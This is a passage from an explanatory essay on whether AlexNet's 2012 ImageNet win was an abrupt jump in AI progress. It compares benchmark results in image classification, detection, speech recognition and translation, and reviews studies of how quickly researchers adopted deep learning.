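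The 2012 categories may have been slightly harder than the 2010 ones. In the same experiment, a single network of essentially the same design made mistakes on 17.0% of the 2010 photographs and 18.2% of the 2012 ones. If the 2012 categories were harder by about a percentage point, the official series slightly understates both AlexNet's gain and the progress that the hand-crafted entries made that year.

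### Naming an object and finding it

In ImageNet's analysis of the 2012 round, AlexNet beat the Tokyo group on nearly all of the 1,000 categories, so its lower average error did not come from huge gains on just a few. Its largest lead in accuracy was 52 percentage points, on weasels, and its largest deficit was 6 points, on fountains.

In localisation, the contest's second task, a program's box around the object counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half the total area the two boxes covered. AlexNet had an error rate of 34.2% using only the supplied data (99.9% confidence interval 33.67% to 34.69%) and 33.5% with extra training data. The runner-up, from Oxford, had an error rate of 50.0%.

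That lead of almost 16 points overstates the progress since 2011, when a University of Amsterdam team won with an error of 42.5%. Amsterdam did not enter the task in 2012, so the runner-up was well behind the previous year's best. From one winner to the next, the error fell by 8.3 points, or 20%. It then fell by 13% to 29.9% in 2013 and by 15% to 25.3% in 2014. Unlike in classification, the 2012 fall was the largest in both points and percentage terms. The comparison with 2011 is unreliable, though, because ImageNet (2011) announced localisation only as a "taster" task, only two teams took part that year, and from 2012 the organisers discarded the 3.5% of images in which the objects were hardest to mark. With only one earlier round, it is also impossible to calculate how many years of progress at the previous rate the 2012 fall represented.

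Most of the gain seems to have come from naming objects correctly more often. The scores in the two tasks suggest that AlexNet placed the box correctly in about 79% of the photographs in which it named the object correctly, compared with about 83% for the Amsterdam team in 2011. AlexNet predicted the position of a box directly from the image, while Oxford trained a separate detector for each category to search the picture. Oxford did better on 175 of the categories, mainly those in which the object is small or appears in different places. On volleyballs, AlexNet was right about 1% of the time, 65 percentage points behind Oxford. The new method's advantage in 2012 was therefore broad in recognizing objects but much less consistent in locating them. This difference matters for the contest's later detection task, in which programs had to find every object in a picture.

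### Whether hand-crafted features had stalled

Hand-crafted methods may have run out of improvements by 2012. The official scores give some support to this: the best hand-crafted entry had an error of 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 26.2% in 2012, the year AlexNet won. If these methods had stalled, any further progress would have required a new one, and extending their earlier trend would overstate how much they would have improved.

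The teams' own notes suggest that hand-crafted systems were still improving in 2012. In its entry description, published by ImageNet, the Xerox team, now working with the French institute INRIA, reported an improvement of about 2% over its previous year's training procedure, tested on the practice photographs. Yet its contest error rose from 25.8% to 27.1%. The Amsterdam team reported an error about 8% lower than that of its 2011 system, but its contest error fell by less than that, from 31.0% to 29.6%. Both discrepancies would be expected if the new categories were harder. If the new categories raised each entry's error by about one point, as the Toronto network's two scores suggest, the best hand-crafted result would have been about 25% on the old categories, and progress would have slowed in 2012 but not stopped.

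The 2013 round gives better evidence because it used the same test photographs as the 2012 round. The National University of Singapore submitted what it called a "traditional framework", built on its winning system from the PASCAL VOC contest, which had an error of 22.4%, according to ImageNet. That was 3.8 points lower than the best hand-crafted entry of 2012, a larger improvement than the 2.4 points between the first two rounds. The Tokyo group reduced the error of its Fisher vector system to 24.4%. Oxford reached 23.1% by stacking two layers of Fisher vectors on top of SIFT and colour measurements, but its system borrowed the idea of several layers from deep learning, so it is a less clear example of the old method.

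Several convolutional networks in the same round did worse than Singapore's traditional entry, with errors between about 23% and 27%. Traditional methods were improving quickly, but the gap between the best traditional entry and the best network still grew slightly, from 9.8 points in 2012 to 10.7 in 2013.

Hand-crafted features also captured something that the networks missed, since combining the two reduced the error. A weighted average of Singapore's convolutional networks had an error of 15.0%, which fell to 14.0% when the team added its traditional system to the average. Oxford's single convolutional network had an error of 17.7% and its layered Fisher vector system had an error of 23.1%, but the two together had an error of 15.2%.

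The 2013 score also makes it possible to measure the trend over a longer period than AI Impacts used. From 2010 to 2013, the best hand-crafted error fell from 28.2% to 22.4%, about 1.9 points a year. At that rate, it would have reached AlexNet's 16.4% about four years after AlexNet did. If it had instead kept falling by 7% of its value each year, it would have reached that level about five years after AlexNet. These estimates are close to AI Impacts' middle figure and depend less on who happened to win in 2011. They assume that people would have kept working on hand-crafted features as hard as before. If AlexNet had not appeared, more groups would probably have kept working on them, and the delay might have been shorter.

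### How both verdicts can be right

Russakovsky and colleagues, who organised the challenge, call 2012 a "turning point", while AI Impacts finds no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The organisers were describing the kind of program that won. Programs using hand-crafted features won the first two rounds and large convolutional networks won every later one in the table, so 2012 would be a turning point even if the winning margin had been small. Their paper also describes a "steady reduction" in classification error every year, so they evidently did not mean that progress began with AlexNet or came all at once.

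AI Impacts measured how many years of progress at the old rate a single result represented. The old rate was fairly fast, with hand-crafted programs improving by a couple of points a year on a test that was only two years old, so a result had to be a large improvement to put it many years ahead. The measure also treats each round separately, so it gives little weight to a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Measured by raw error rate, the 2013 and 2014 results were each only about one year ahead of the old trend, but together with AlexNet they reduced the error from 25.8% to 6.7% in three years.

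## Whether other benchmarks jumped at the same time

Published scores show that deep networks overtook older methods in speech recognition before the 2012 ImageNet contest, in object detection about a year after it, and in machine translation later still. Popular accounts often describe 2012 instead as a single break across several fields. Entropic Thoughts' short blog post *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, for example, claims that "something weird happened" in 2012 or 2013, and that object detection improved first, after years without progress, followed by speech recognition and image recognition.

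### Speech recognition

Speech researchers usually score a program by its word error rate. They line up its transcript with a correct one and count the words it replaced with others (S), left out (D) and added (I). If the correct transcript has N words, then

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

If a speaker says "the cat sat down" and the program writes "the cat sat on town", it has added one word and replaced another, so its word error rate is 2/4, or 50%. The rate can exceed 100%, because a program can add any number of words. The phone error rate applies the same formula to phones, the individual sounds that make up words.

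Most speech recognition systems of the time combined two statistical models, according to Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*. A hidden Markov model treated speech as a sequence of states, each a piece of a sound, which allowed for differences in speaking speed. A Gaussian mixture model estimated how well each state matched a short slice of the recording. The new systems kept the hidden Markov model and replaced only the Gaussian mixture model with a deep network, which typically took 11 neighbouring slices as input. To train the network, they needed an older system to label each slice with its state. Deep learning entered speech recognition as one part of an existing system, whereas AlexNet replaced almost the whole vision pipeline.

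The first results came in 2009 on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences. In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton used a graphics processor to train a network on 462 speakers, then tested it on 24 others. Its phone error rate was 23.0%, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier method they list, which is 6% fewer errors. This slightly overstates the improvement, because 23.0% was the lowest test score among several versions of the network. Of the versions in the paper's tables, the one that did best on separate practice recordings had a test error of 23.5%.

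In 2010 another network, described in *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine* by Dahl et al., reached an error rate of 20.5%. But the older method was improving too. Hinton and colleagues write that at about the time of the first deep results, another group made similar progress on TIMIT with techniques developed for larger tasks. Hinton and colleagues' table lists a tuned Gaussian mixture system with an error rate of 21.7%, lower than that of the first deep network. The 2010 network made only about 6% fewer errors than this system. They also warn that gains on TIMIT don't always carry over to tasks with large vocabularies and less controlled recordings.

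The gains on larger tasks were bigger, though very uneven. Hinton and colleagues' joint paper for research groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM compares old and new systems on five tasks.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Older system's error | Deep network's error | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 33% |
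| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The Bing figures are the share of sentences with any mistake, and the others are word error rates. Both systems in each row learned from the same recordings, except that Google's older voice input system had more than the newer one's 5,870 hours. The paper came out in November 2012, a month after the ImageNet workshop, but Microsoft researchers had already published the Bing result in 2010 and the Switchboard result in 2011. Dating the advances by the paper would make it look as if speech and vision jumped together.

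The Switchboard result was the most striking. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, reported that one-third fall in error a year before AlexNet reduced the ImageNet error by 36%. Hinton and colleagues show how it came about. A network with a single hidden layer, given one slice at a time, had an error of 29.4%, worse than the Gaussian mixture system. Adding five more slices on each side reduced this to 25.7%. The largest reduction came from depth, as using seven hidden layers with about the same total number of adjustable values lowered the error to 19.6%. Most of the remaining reduction came from using the new network to relabel the training data more accurately.

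Whether this counts as a jump depends on which older system you compare it with. In a shorter paper with the same title, Yu, Seide and Li (2012) also report their group's best result with Gaussian mixtures, an error rate of 18.6% on the same calls. That system was trained on 2,000 hours of speech, adapted to each speaker and processed each recording several times. The deep network processed each recording once, without adapting to the speaker. On two other sets of calls, the deep network had a lower error rate on one (16.1% against 17.1%) and a higher one on the other (27.5% against 25.2%).

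A chart of the best scores would thus show almost no improvement in 2011, while a comparison with equal training data shows a drop in errors about as large as AlexNet's. The ImageNet contest didn't raise this problem, because every team in the main ranking had the same training photographs and could process them however it liked. Seide and colleagues had found a way to reach the existing record with much less training data. This mattered a great deal to researchers, who could expect further gains from giving the new method more data, but it is a different kind of advance from beating the record by nine points, as AlexNet did.

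### Object detection

In object detection, a program has to find every object of certain kinds in a picture and draw a box around each. The ImageNet contest added this task in 2013, with 200 categories. The usual score is mean average precision, which is built from two fractions:

precision = correct boxes / all boxes the program returned

recall = correct boxes / all objects in the pictures

The program gives each box a confidence score. If it returns only the highest-scoring boxes, precision is usually high and recall is low. As it returns more boxes, recall rises and precision tends to fall. Average precision is the average of the precision over these levels of recall. Suppose the pictures contain two dogs and a program returns three boxes, which from highest score to lowest are right, wrong and right. Precision is 1/1 when it finds the first dog and 2/3 when it finds the second, so in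 the simplest version of the calculation the average precision is 83%. A second box around the same dog would count as wrong. Mean average precision is the mean of the average precision for each category, and a higher figure is better, unlike with an error rate.

In 2013, a year after AlexNet, a system based mainly on hand-designed features won this task. The system, built by a team from the University of Amsterdam and the company Euvision, had a mean average precision of 22.6%. It picked out candidate regions in each picture, described them with SIFT measurements of colour and edges, and classified the descriptions. It then adjusted its scores using a convolutional network's estimate of which objects the whole picture was likely to contain. ImageNet also lists the team's run without the network, which scored 19.2%, so the network added 3.4 points.

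Convolutional networks had a large advantage in naming objects that year, but entries that relied on them alone did no better than traditional ones at finding objects. The best of these, from New York University, reached 19.4% after training on the contest's classification photographs. NEC reached 19.6% with only hand-designed features. A University of Toronto group that slid a convolutional network across each picture got 11.5%, and a deliberately simple network from the University of Illinois got 1.0%.

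Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) report in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* that people at the 2012 ImageNet workshop "vigorously debated" what AlexNet's win meant. The main question was how far it would carry over to detection in the older PASCAL VOC contest. Girshick's team answered it in November 2013 with a system called R-CNN.

R-CNN starts with about 2,000 candidate regions per picture, found with the same technique the Amsterdam team used. It stretches or squeezes each region into a square of fixed size and runs it through a close copy of AlexNet. It then takes 4,096 numbers from one of the last layers as a description of the region, rather than using the network's own classification. A separate support vector machine for each category, such as bicycles, uses this description to decide whether the region contains that kind of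 object. On the 2010 PASCAL pictures, R-CNN had a mean average precision of 43.5%. An Amsterdam system that used the same kind of regions with hand-designed features had 35.1%, and the best older system in the comparison had 36.6%.

PASCAL had too few pictures to train such a large network from scratch, so Girshick and colleagues first trained it on ImageNet photographs, using labels that named an object but did not mark its location with a box. They then fine-tuned the network by continuing the training on regions from PASCAL pictures. They started this stage at a hundredth of the original learning rate so that the network would adapt without losing what it had learned.

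On the 2007 PASCAL pictures, the best older system in the R-CNN paper's table had a mean average precision of 34.3%. R-CNN reached up to 43.4% when its network had trained only on ImageNet photographs, and 48.0% after fine-tuning on PASCAL. About two thirds of the gain thus came before the network had trained on any PASCAL pictures. The gain reflects more than a change of method, because R-CNN also learned from over a million extra labelled photographs. Training does not change hand-designed features, so they could not have used these photographs in the same way.

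### How much of the 2014 detection gain came from data

In the 2014 ImageNet detection contest, Google's team raised the best mean average precision from 22.6% to 43.9%. But the organisers had enlarged the detection training set that year, and Google also trained its networks on the classification photographs. The best entry that used only the supplied detection data, from the National University of Singapore, scored 37.2%, according to ImageNet.

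Russakovsky and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the data from that of the methods by comparing results on the same test pictures.

| What changed | System | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger detection training set | Amsterdam, 2013 system | 22.6% | 26.3% | 3.7 |
| Larger detection training set | R-CNN | 31.4% | 34.5% | 3.1 |
| Classification photographs added | NEC, 2013 | 19.6% | 20.9% | 1.3 |
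| Classification photographs added | Amsterdam, 2014 system | 32.0% | 35.4% | 3.4 |
| Method only | Amsterdam, 2013 to 2014 | 26.3% | 32.0% | 5.8 |

The organisers calculated the last gain before rounding. They conclude that added data explains only about 1 to 4 points of the 21.3-point rise, and that most of the rise came from better methods.

The range of 1 to 4 points describes each addition separately, and Google's entry benefited from both. The two largest estimates add up to about 7 points, which still leaves about 14 for the methods. The effects of data and methods are also harder to separate than the table suggests. NEC's second entry, for example, used the classification photographs through features from a neural network, so its 1.3 points reflect a change of method as well as extra data. The same photographs may also help one method more than another. Even so, the conclusion seems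 safe, because the Singapore entry did not use the classification photographs and still scored almost 11 points higher than Amsterdam's 2013 system did with the larger detection set.

### Machine translation

Translation has no single right answer, so researchers compare a program's output with a human translation. The usual score is BLEU:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the program's translation that also occur in the human one, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. B is less than 1 for translations that are too short, which lowers their score, and is otherwise 1. A good translation can get a low score because it uses different words from the human one. The main test in the early neural work was a set of English sentences from the 2014 WMT workshop to be translated into French, with only one human translation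 per sentence.

The standard method before 2014 was phrase-based translation. The program divided a sentence into short phrases, looked up possible translations and their probabilities in a table, and searched for the most likely combination. As in speech, neural networks were first added as one component of the existing system. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (June 2014) started with a phrase-based system that scored 33.3. Adding a network that rated pairs of phrases raised the score to 34.5, according to *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017).

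Three months later, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le did without the phrase table altogether in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014). Sutskever had been one of AlexNet's three creators. One network read the English sentence word by word and turned it into 8,000 numbers. Another then wrote the French sentence one word at a time, based on those numbers and the words it had already written. The networks learned from 12 million pairs of sentences in about ten days on eight graphics processors. Feeding in the English words in reverse order raised the score from 25.9 to 30.6, probably because it put the beginning of the English sentence next to the beginning of the French one.

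An average of five such networks scored 34.8, 1.5 points above the phrase-based system. But that system was the free program Moses with its default settings, and the best 2014 contest entry scored 37.0. A single network scored 30.6, below both. When Sutskever and colleagues used their networks only to choose among 1,000 candidate translations from the phrase-based system, they got 36.5, which was 0.5 points below the best entry. BLEU scores also vary with how they are calculated. The contest's website used a different calculation and gave the best entry 35.8 rather than 37.0, a difference almost as large as the new method's lead over Moses.

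Neural translation then caught up gradually. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) says its quality "crept closer" to that of phrase-based systems on common tests. It says a later system was perhaps the first to truly beat a leading phrase-based system, by 0.5 points on the same English–French test. It adds that nobody had yet systematically compared neural translation with the large phrase-based systems in companies' products.

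Google's system scored 41.2 on the test in 2016, about 4 points above the best 2014 entry. Some of that gain may not reflect better translation. Google's researchers had refined the system by training it directly to raise its BLEU score, and *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* notes that human judges saw no improvement from this. Still, the neural method went from slightly below the record to clearly above it within two years.

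### One break or a staggered series

The results in the table are spread over seven years. Lower error rates are better, as are higher mean average precision and BLEU scores.

| Test | Measure | Older score | Deep learning score | Date | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones (TIMIT) | Phone error | 24.4% | 23.0% | 2009 | −6% |
| Telephone calls, same training data | Word error | 27.4% | 18.5% | 2011 | −33% |
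| Telephone calls, best older system | Word error | 18.6% | 18.5% | 2011 | −1% |
| Naming objects (ImageNet) | Top-5 error | 25.8% | 16.4% | 2012 | −36% |
| Detection (ImageNet) | Mean average precision | 19.6% | 19.4% | 2013 | −1% |
| Detection (PASCAL VOC 2010) | Mean average precision | 36.6% | 43.5% | 2013 | +19% |
| Detection (ImageNet), same detection data | Mean average precision | 26.3% | 37.2% | 2014 | +41% |
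| English to French | BLEU | 37.0 | 34.8 | 2014 | −6% |
| English to French | BLEU | 37.0 | 41.2 | 2016 | +11% |

The older score of 26.3% comes from the Amsterdam system that used a network to adjust its results, so the best purely hand-designed system would probably have scored lower.

These benchmarks improved at different times. AlexNet cannot have started the change in speech recognition, because the Switchboard result came a year earlier and the first phone recognition results three years earlier. Object detection improved within about 13 months of AlexNet, and it is the only case with a direct technical link, since R-CNN contained a copy of AlexNet. In translation, the neural method was still behind the best older systems two years after the contest.

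The changes within each field also tended to be less abrupt than in image classification. AlexNet won by a wide margin the first time a large convolutional network entered the ImageNet contest. The early networks in speech, detection and translation were often parts of older systems, or roughly matched them, and took a year or two to build a clear lead.

The percentages in the last column don't reliably show which jump was largest. R-CNN raised mean average precision on PASCAL VOC by 19%, but closed only 11% of the gap to a perfect score. BLEU has no meaningful perfect score, because even a professional translator would seldom choose exactly the same words as the reference translation.

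AI Impacts converted the ImageNet classification result into years of past progress, but the same can't be done for these results, because the earlier records are too sparse or, in one case, show no recent progress. ImageNet detection had no round before 2013. The Switchboard papers compare old and new systems at a single date, and the translation comparison uses the best older system from only one year. The phone recognition paper lists nine earlier methods but ranks them instead of giving results by year. PASCAL VOC had several earlier rounds, but Girshick and colleagues write that systems in its last round, in 2012, did no better than those of 2011, so there is no past rate of progress to divide by. ImageNet classification has the firmest baseline of the group, though it had only two earlier rounds.

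## How quickly researchers changed methods

In the ImageNet contest a year after AlexNet's win, almost every team used a convolutional network. Published work in computer vision took several years to make the same switch. Deep learning was still rare in most other sciences in 2018.

### First reactions

Researchers at first disagreed about how important the result was, and at the October 2012 workshop they debated what it meant for object detection. Several programmers who discussed the results online at about the same time were unimpressed. One pointed out that only seven teams had competed and that the network had won just two of the three tasks. Another suspected that a slightly different set of pictures would have produced a different winner. A more technical objection was that the gain came from better image features, so a support vector machine given the same features would do about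 as well as a neural network.

Others replied that the winner led the runner-up by about 11 points, while only about one point separated second and third place. They also stressed that the Toronto team had fed raw pixels into its program, whereas its rivals relied on feature detectors that had taken years of research to develop. One of those who replied predicted that neural networks would revolutionize computer vision.

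An online argument among programmers is weak evidence of what vision researchers thought, but later work tested two of the doubts. R-CNN, the detection system of November 2013, passed a network's features to support vector machines and beat the older systems, so the choice of final classifier turned out to matter little. But the network had learned those features from examples, which the older method could not do. R-CNN also succeeded on photographs from a different contest, so the advantage was not limited to ImageNet's test pictures.

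LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote in a 2015 review of deep learning that the AlexNet paper "precipitated the rapid adoption of deep learning by the computer vision community". All three had promoted neural networks for decades, and Hinton was one of AlexNet's creators, so their account is worth checking against what other researchers did.

### The contest teams of 2013

According to Russakovsky and colleagues, 21 teams entered the contest in its first three years combined. Another 24 entered in 2013, and 36 entered in 2014, submitting 123 entries. Part of the growth in 2013 came from the new detection task, since six teams entered only that. The other 18 entered the classification task, more than twice the total number of teams in 2012.

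ImageNet published the teams' own descriptions of their methods alongside the 2013 scores. Sorting the teams by these descriptions gives the following counts.

| Method | Classification teams | Detection teams |
|---|---|---|
| Deep networks only | 13 | 4 |
| Deep networks and hand-crafted features | 3 | 3 |
| Hand-crafted features only | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 8 |

In classification, the adoption share was 72% if only teams that relied entirely on convolutional networks count, and 89% if any use counts.

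Some of these teams shared members, so they did not all make the decision independently. Matthew Zeiler entered once for his start-up, Clarifai, and once with Rob Fergus of New York University, who was also on the university's other team. Two teams shared members from the Beijing laboratory of the telecoms company Orange, and two others shared members from Microsoft Research. Counting overlapping teams as one leaves 14 groups, of which 12 (86%) used a convolutional network, so the overlaps hardly affect the result.

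Newcomers entered most of the networks in 2013, though some returning teams also adopted them. Only seven teams had competed in 2012, so at least 17 of the 24 teams in 2013 had not competed the year before. The returning groups that had used hand-crafted features in 2012 responded in different ways. Amsterdam entered a combination of convolutional networks in classification. Oxford entered a convolutional network, its layered Fisher vectors and a mixture of the two. Tokyo used only Fisher vectors in 2013 but combined them with a network in 2014, according to ImageNet.

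Seven of the eight detection teams used a deep network somewhere in their systems that year, but entries that relied on networks alone did no better than traditional ones. Adding a network did not always help. A researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China used a network's prediction about the whole image to adjust the scores of a traditional detector, and the mean average precision fell from 10.5% to 7.5%. The teams evidently expected networks to work for detection before anyone had shown in the contest that they did.

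Russakovsky and colleagues report that almost all teams in the 2014 ImageNet challenge built on convolutional networks, and that all the leading teams relied on them heavily. In the classification track that allowed only the supplied data, three teams still mentioned traditional features or Fisher vectors in their descriptions, each time in combination with a network.

However, contest teams are a poor sample of researchers in general. They want to win, and last year's winning method is an obvious place to start. Researchers who believed in hand-crafted features but expected to lose with them could choose not to enter, which would raise the share of teams using deep learning even if nobody had changed their mind.

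### Why the method was easy to copy

Ten of the 16 classification teams that used convolutional networks in 2013 referred in their descriptions to the Toronto team's entry, paper or code. Adobe's team wrote that its program was based on the paper, and a Microsoft team started from the 2012 winner. The National University of Singapore's team thanked Krizhevsky for sharing his core code. Another team built its network with cuda-convnet, software that Krizhevsky had made public.

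A group at the University of California, Berkeley, entered a deliberate copy of AlexNet. The program, called decaf, used the same design and training procedure but left out one step, in which the Toronto team had altered the colours of training pictures to add variety. Decaf had an error of 19.2%, about one percentage point worse than the original single network, and the Berkeley group attributed the difference to the missing step. The group said it had entered mainly to promote the software, which anyone could download, and promised to release the trained network as well.

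People who reuse a trained network don't need a million labelled photographs or a week of computing. They can pass the numbers from one of its later layers to an ordinary classifier, as R-CNN did. In an early 2014 contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data competitions, entrants had to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. Pierre Sermanet, a former student of LeCun's, won with a convolutional network that was right 98.9% of the time. The runner-up appears to have used the reuse method, with ready-made features from decaf, according to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (2014).

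Training a network from scratch didn't take much hardware or time either. AlexNet took five to six days on two graphics processors. In 2013 Clarifai trained a network of 65 million adjustable numbers in ten days on a single processor, and IBM's team also needed ten days on one. A team from Orange and a Beijing university took a week. All the teams got the same labelled photographs for free.

The fastest network to train, among those described that year, was a convolutional network from a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, which trained its 35 million parameters on one processor in two days. Its error rate of 26.2% was the worst of the 13 teams that used only networks, but it matched that of the 2012 runner-up, the best hand-crafted system a year earlier.

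A few entries suggest, but can't prove, that convolutional networks needed less accumulated expertise than hand-crafted features to produce a respectable score. IBM's team submitted a classifier based on low-level image features, which had an error of 66.3%, and a separate convolutional network, which had an error of 20.8%. A two-person team, one of them a high-school student, combined 15 kinds of ready-made features on a desktop computer and had an error of 82.0%. The Tokyo team, with years of experience, had an error of 24.4% with Fisher vectors. Andrew Howard, a consultant working alone, came fourth among the classification teams with a set of convolutional networks and an error of 13.6%.

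Matching AlexNet was harder. Seven of the 16 teams had higher error rates than the 18.2% that the Toronto team's single network had achieved on the practice photographs, even though some of the seven averaged the predictions of several networks. Small choices in training evidently made a large difference, and published papers did not describe all of them.

### What vision papers said

Outside the contests, vision researchers had less reason to copy the latest winning method. Russakovsky and colleagues note that two top vision conferences gave their 2013 best paper awards to work on large-scale recognition. One of these papers described a system that used hand-crafted features and could detect 100,000 kinds of object on a single computer.

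In *Citations Are Late*, Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026) tracked the methods used in 35,265 computer vision papers from 2010 to 2019, all from arXiv, a website where researchers share their work, often before formal publication. In 2010, 45% of the papers used hand-crafted features and none used deep convolutional networks. By 2019, only 1% used hand-crafted features, while about 79% used deep convolutional networks. More than half of the 2010 papers used neither, so the networks must also have replaced other methods or spread into problems that few people had worked on before.

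Shares nine years apart show how complete the change was but not when it began, so Ustyuzhanin and colleagues examined what authors wrote in each quarter. They used keywords to select 19,243 papers on topics where one method could have replaced the other. They then had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each title and abstract and record which family of methods the paper used, whether it took hand-crafted features for granted, whether it disputed the need for them, and whether it reported problems with them. They instructed the model to copy out the words that supported its judgements and not to use outside knowledge.

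The researchers calculated the share of papers of each kind in every quarter and averaged it with the previous quarter's to reduce noise. They compared the result with a threshold:

threshold = μ + 2σ

Here μ is the average share during a baseline period and σ is its standard deviation, which measures how much the share normally varies. A change counts as detected in the first quarter when the share is above the threshold, provided it is also above it in the next quarter. If an average of 4% of papers disputed the old method during the baseline period, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the threshold would be 7%.

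They also measured how much the mix of methods changed from one quarter to the next:

S = Σᵢ Pₜ(i) × ln(Pₜ(i) / Pₜ₋₁(i))

Pₜ(i) is the share of method i in the current quarter, and Pₜ₋₁(i) is its share in the previous quarter. If two methods go from 50% each to 60% and 40%, S is 0.02. If they go to 90% and 10% instead, S is 0.37. S is therefore large for sudden changes and very small for slow ones, even if the slow ones eventually go just as far.

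| Measure | First detected |
|---|---|
| Papers that dispute the need for hand-crafted features | First quarter of 2013 |
| Change in the mix of methods (S) | First quarter of 2014 |
| Papers that report problems with hand-crafted features | Second quarter of 2014 |

Open dispute became noticeable one quarter after AlexNet, and the methods researchers used changed a year later. This order makes sense because it takes less time to write that a method is unnecessary than to replace it. The exact quarters are less certain. The figures are averaged, so the one for early 2013 includes papers from the last months of 2012, and Ustyuzhanin and colleagues warn against reading too much into the precise date.

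For comparison, they ran the same analysis on language research, where the newer Transformer network replaced recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. The share of recurrent networks fell from 43% in 2016 to 7% in 2022, while the share of Transformers rose from zero to 47%. By their rules, the measure S never detected this change, partly because it was too gradual. This is some evidence that vision research changed more abruptly than language research did a few years later, although S was also noisy in the early years of the language data, when there were few papers.

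The paper aimed partly to detect such changes sooner than an older index, which checks whether later papers cite a new work instead of the work before it. This index needs five years of citations, so it could not have registered AlexNet before the end of 2017, 19 quarters after the first sign in the abstracts. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues acknowledge that this lead comes entirely from the index's built-in delay. The vision abstracts gave no advance warning of AlexNet.

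A comparison group of vision papers on datasets and classical geometry showed the same signs much later and only a quarter to a third as strongly, which helps rule out a general change in how people wrote. The group was not entirely separate, because deep learning eventually reached those topics too.

Ustyuzhanin and colleagues also chose both cases because they already knew that a new method had won, so the results don't show how often the same signs appear without a new method winning. The language model had been trained on text written after those wins, which may have biased its judgements of early abstracts. The abstracts supported all 41 of the positive judgements that were checked, but no person labelled the vision papers independently. People did label 97 language abstracts, and the majority verdict of a panel of models was right on 74% of them, or 88% when the paper was clearly on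 the topic. Errors of that size would matter little to a fall from 45% to 1%, but they could easily shift the date of a small early rise.

### Mentioning, citing and using

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Delineating Knowledge Domains in the Scientific Literature Using Visual Information*, looked at figures to try to distinguish papers that used neural networks from those that only mentioned them in an abstract or cited AlexNet as related work. They reasoned that a mention or a citation takes almost no effort, but a diagram of a neural network takes enough that it is only worth drawing if the paper really uses one.

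Yang and colleagues labelled 10,651 figures, trained a program to recognise network diagrams, and ran it on 60,000 figures from computer science papers on arXiv. They compared the yearly number of papers with such a diagram, the number with "neural network" or "deep learning" in the abstract, and citations of well-known deep learning papers. Mentions of neural networks and citations of AlexNet both rose between 2012 and 2014. The number of diagrams did not rise in those years, but increased sharply in 2015 in artificial intelligence, machine learning, vision and language research. Yang and colleagues conclude that researchers discussed the new method for some time before they adopted it.

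This cannot be the whole explanation, because 16 of the 18 classification teams in the 2013 contest had working networks. Contestants may have adopted networks earlier than other researchers, but counting diagrams probably also misses much of the use of networks. A group that ran AlexNet's design unchanged, or took its features from DeCAF, could cite the original instead of drawing it again. A diagram is more useful to a group that has designed a new network. The 2015 increase in diagrams may therefore show when many groups began to build their own networks, a later stage than using someone else's.

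The program's mistakes make the date even less certain. In tests, about a quarter of the figures it identified as network diagrams were something else, usually flow charts, and it missed 17% of the real ones. These errors could have hidden a small increase in 2013 or 2014. All three series are also counts, not shares, so they would rise somewhat just because researchers posted more papers.

Citations changed more slowly than words or diagrams, except for citations of AlexNet itself. Citations of two of the most influential later networks, from Oxford and Microsoft, did not grow similarly fast until 2017. Judged by citations of those two papers, the change came about two years later than it did in diagrams and about four years later than it did in contest entries.

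### Established machine learning researchers

AlexNet came from a machine learning group, but most machine learning researchers had not been working on neural networks. According to Bao, Lu and Li's *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2026), many thought deep networks were computationally impractical and lacked theory. Bao and colleagues identified 5,359 researchers who had published at least one paper between 2003 and 2012 at ICML or NeurIPS, the field's two leading conferences at the time, and tracked their papers there until 2022. On average, they had been publishing for more than a decade when deep learning took off.

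In 2013 LeCun, Bengio and others founded ICLR, a conference specifically for deep learning. Bao and colleagues used it as a guide to what deep learning researchers cared about. They picked ten keywords from each abstract, using a formula that favours words that are frequent in that abstract but rare in others from the same year. They then compared how often each ICLR keyword appeared at ICLR and at two older conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. The gap shrank over the following decade. The 50 keywords that had been most typical of ICLR became more common at ICML and NeurIPS, so the convergence did not come only from ICLR growing broader. It could reflect reviewers' preferences, a change in what people submitted, or both.

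To see how individuals responded, the researchers calculated a persistence score for each person and year, which measured how closely the person's new papers resembled all their earlier papers at the two conferences. A language model called SPECTER2 turned each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for papers on similar subjects, and the researchers scored the resemblance from 0 to 100. Most people had many old papers and only a few new ones, which would have distorted the comparison. The researchers therefore compared the new papers with a random sample of the same number of old ones, repeated this 1,000 times and took the average. The typical score was 41.

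The persistence score measures how far researchers changed direction but not which direction they took, so a high score does not necessarily mean that someone rejected deep learning. Someone who had studied neural networks since the 1990s and carried on would score high, while someone who moved from one traditional method to another would score low. Someone who applied deep learning to a problem they had long worked on would count as having moved away from their earlier work.

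Bao and colleagues then tested whether persistence went with success. They ranked each paper by its citations among all papers at the same conference in the same year, from 0 to 100, and averaged the ranks of each person's papers. In simplified form, their equation is

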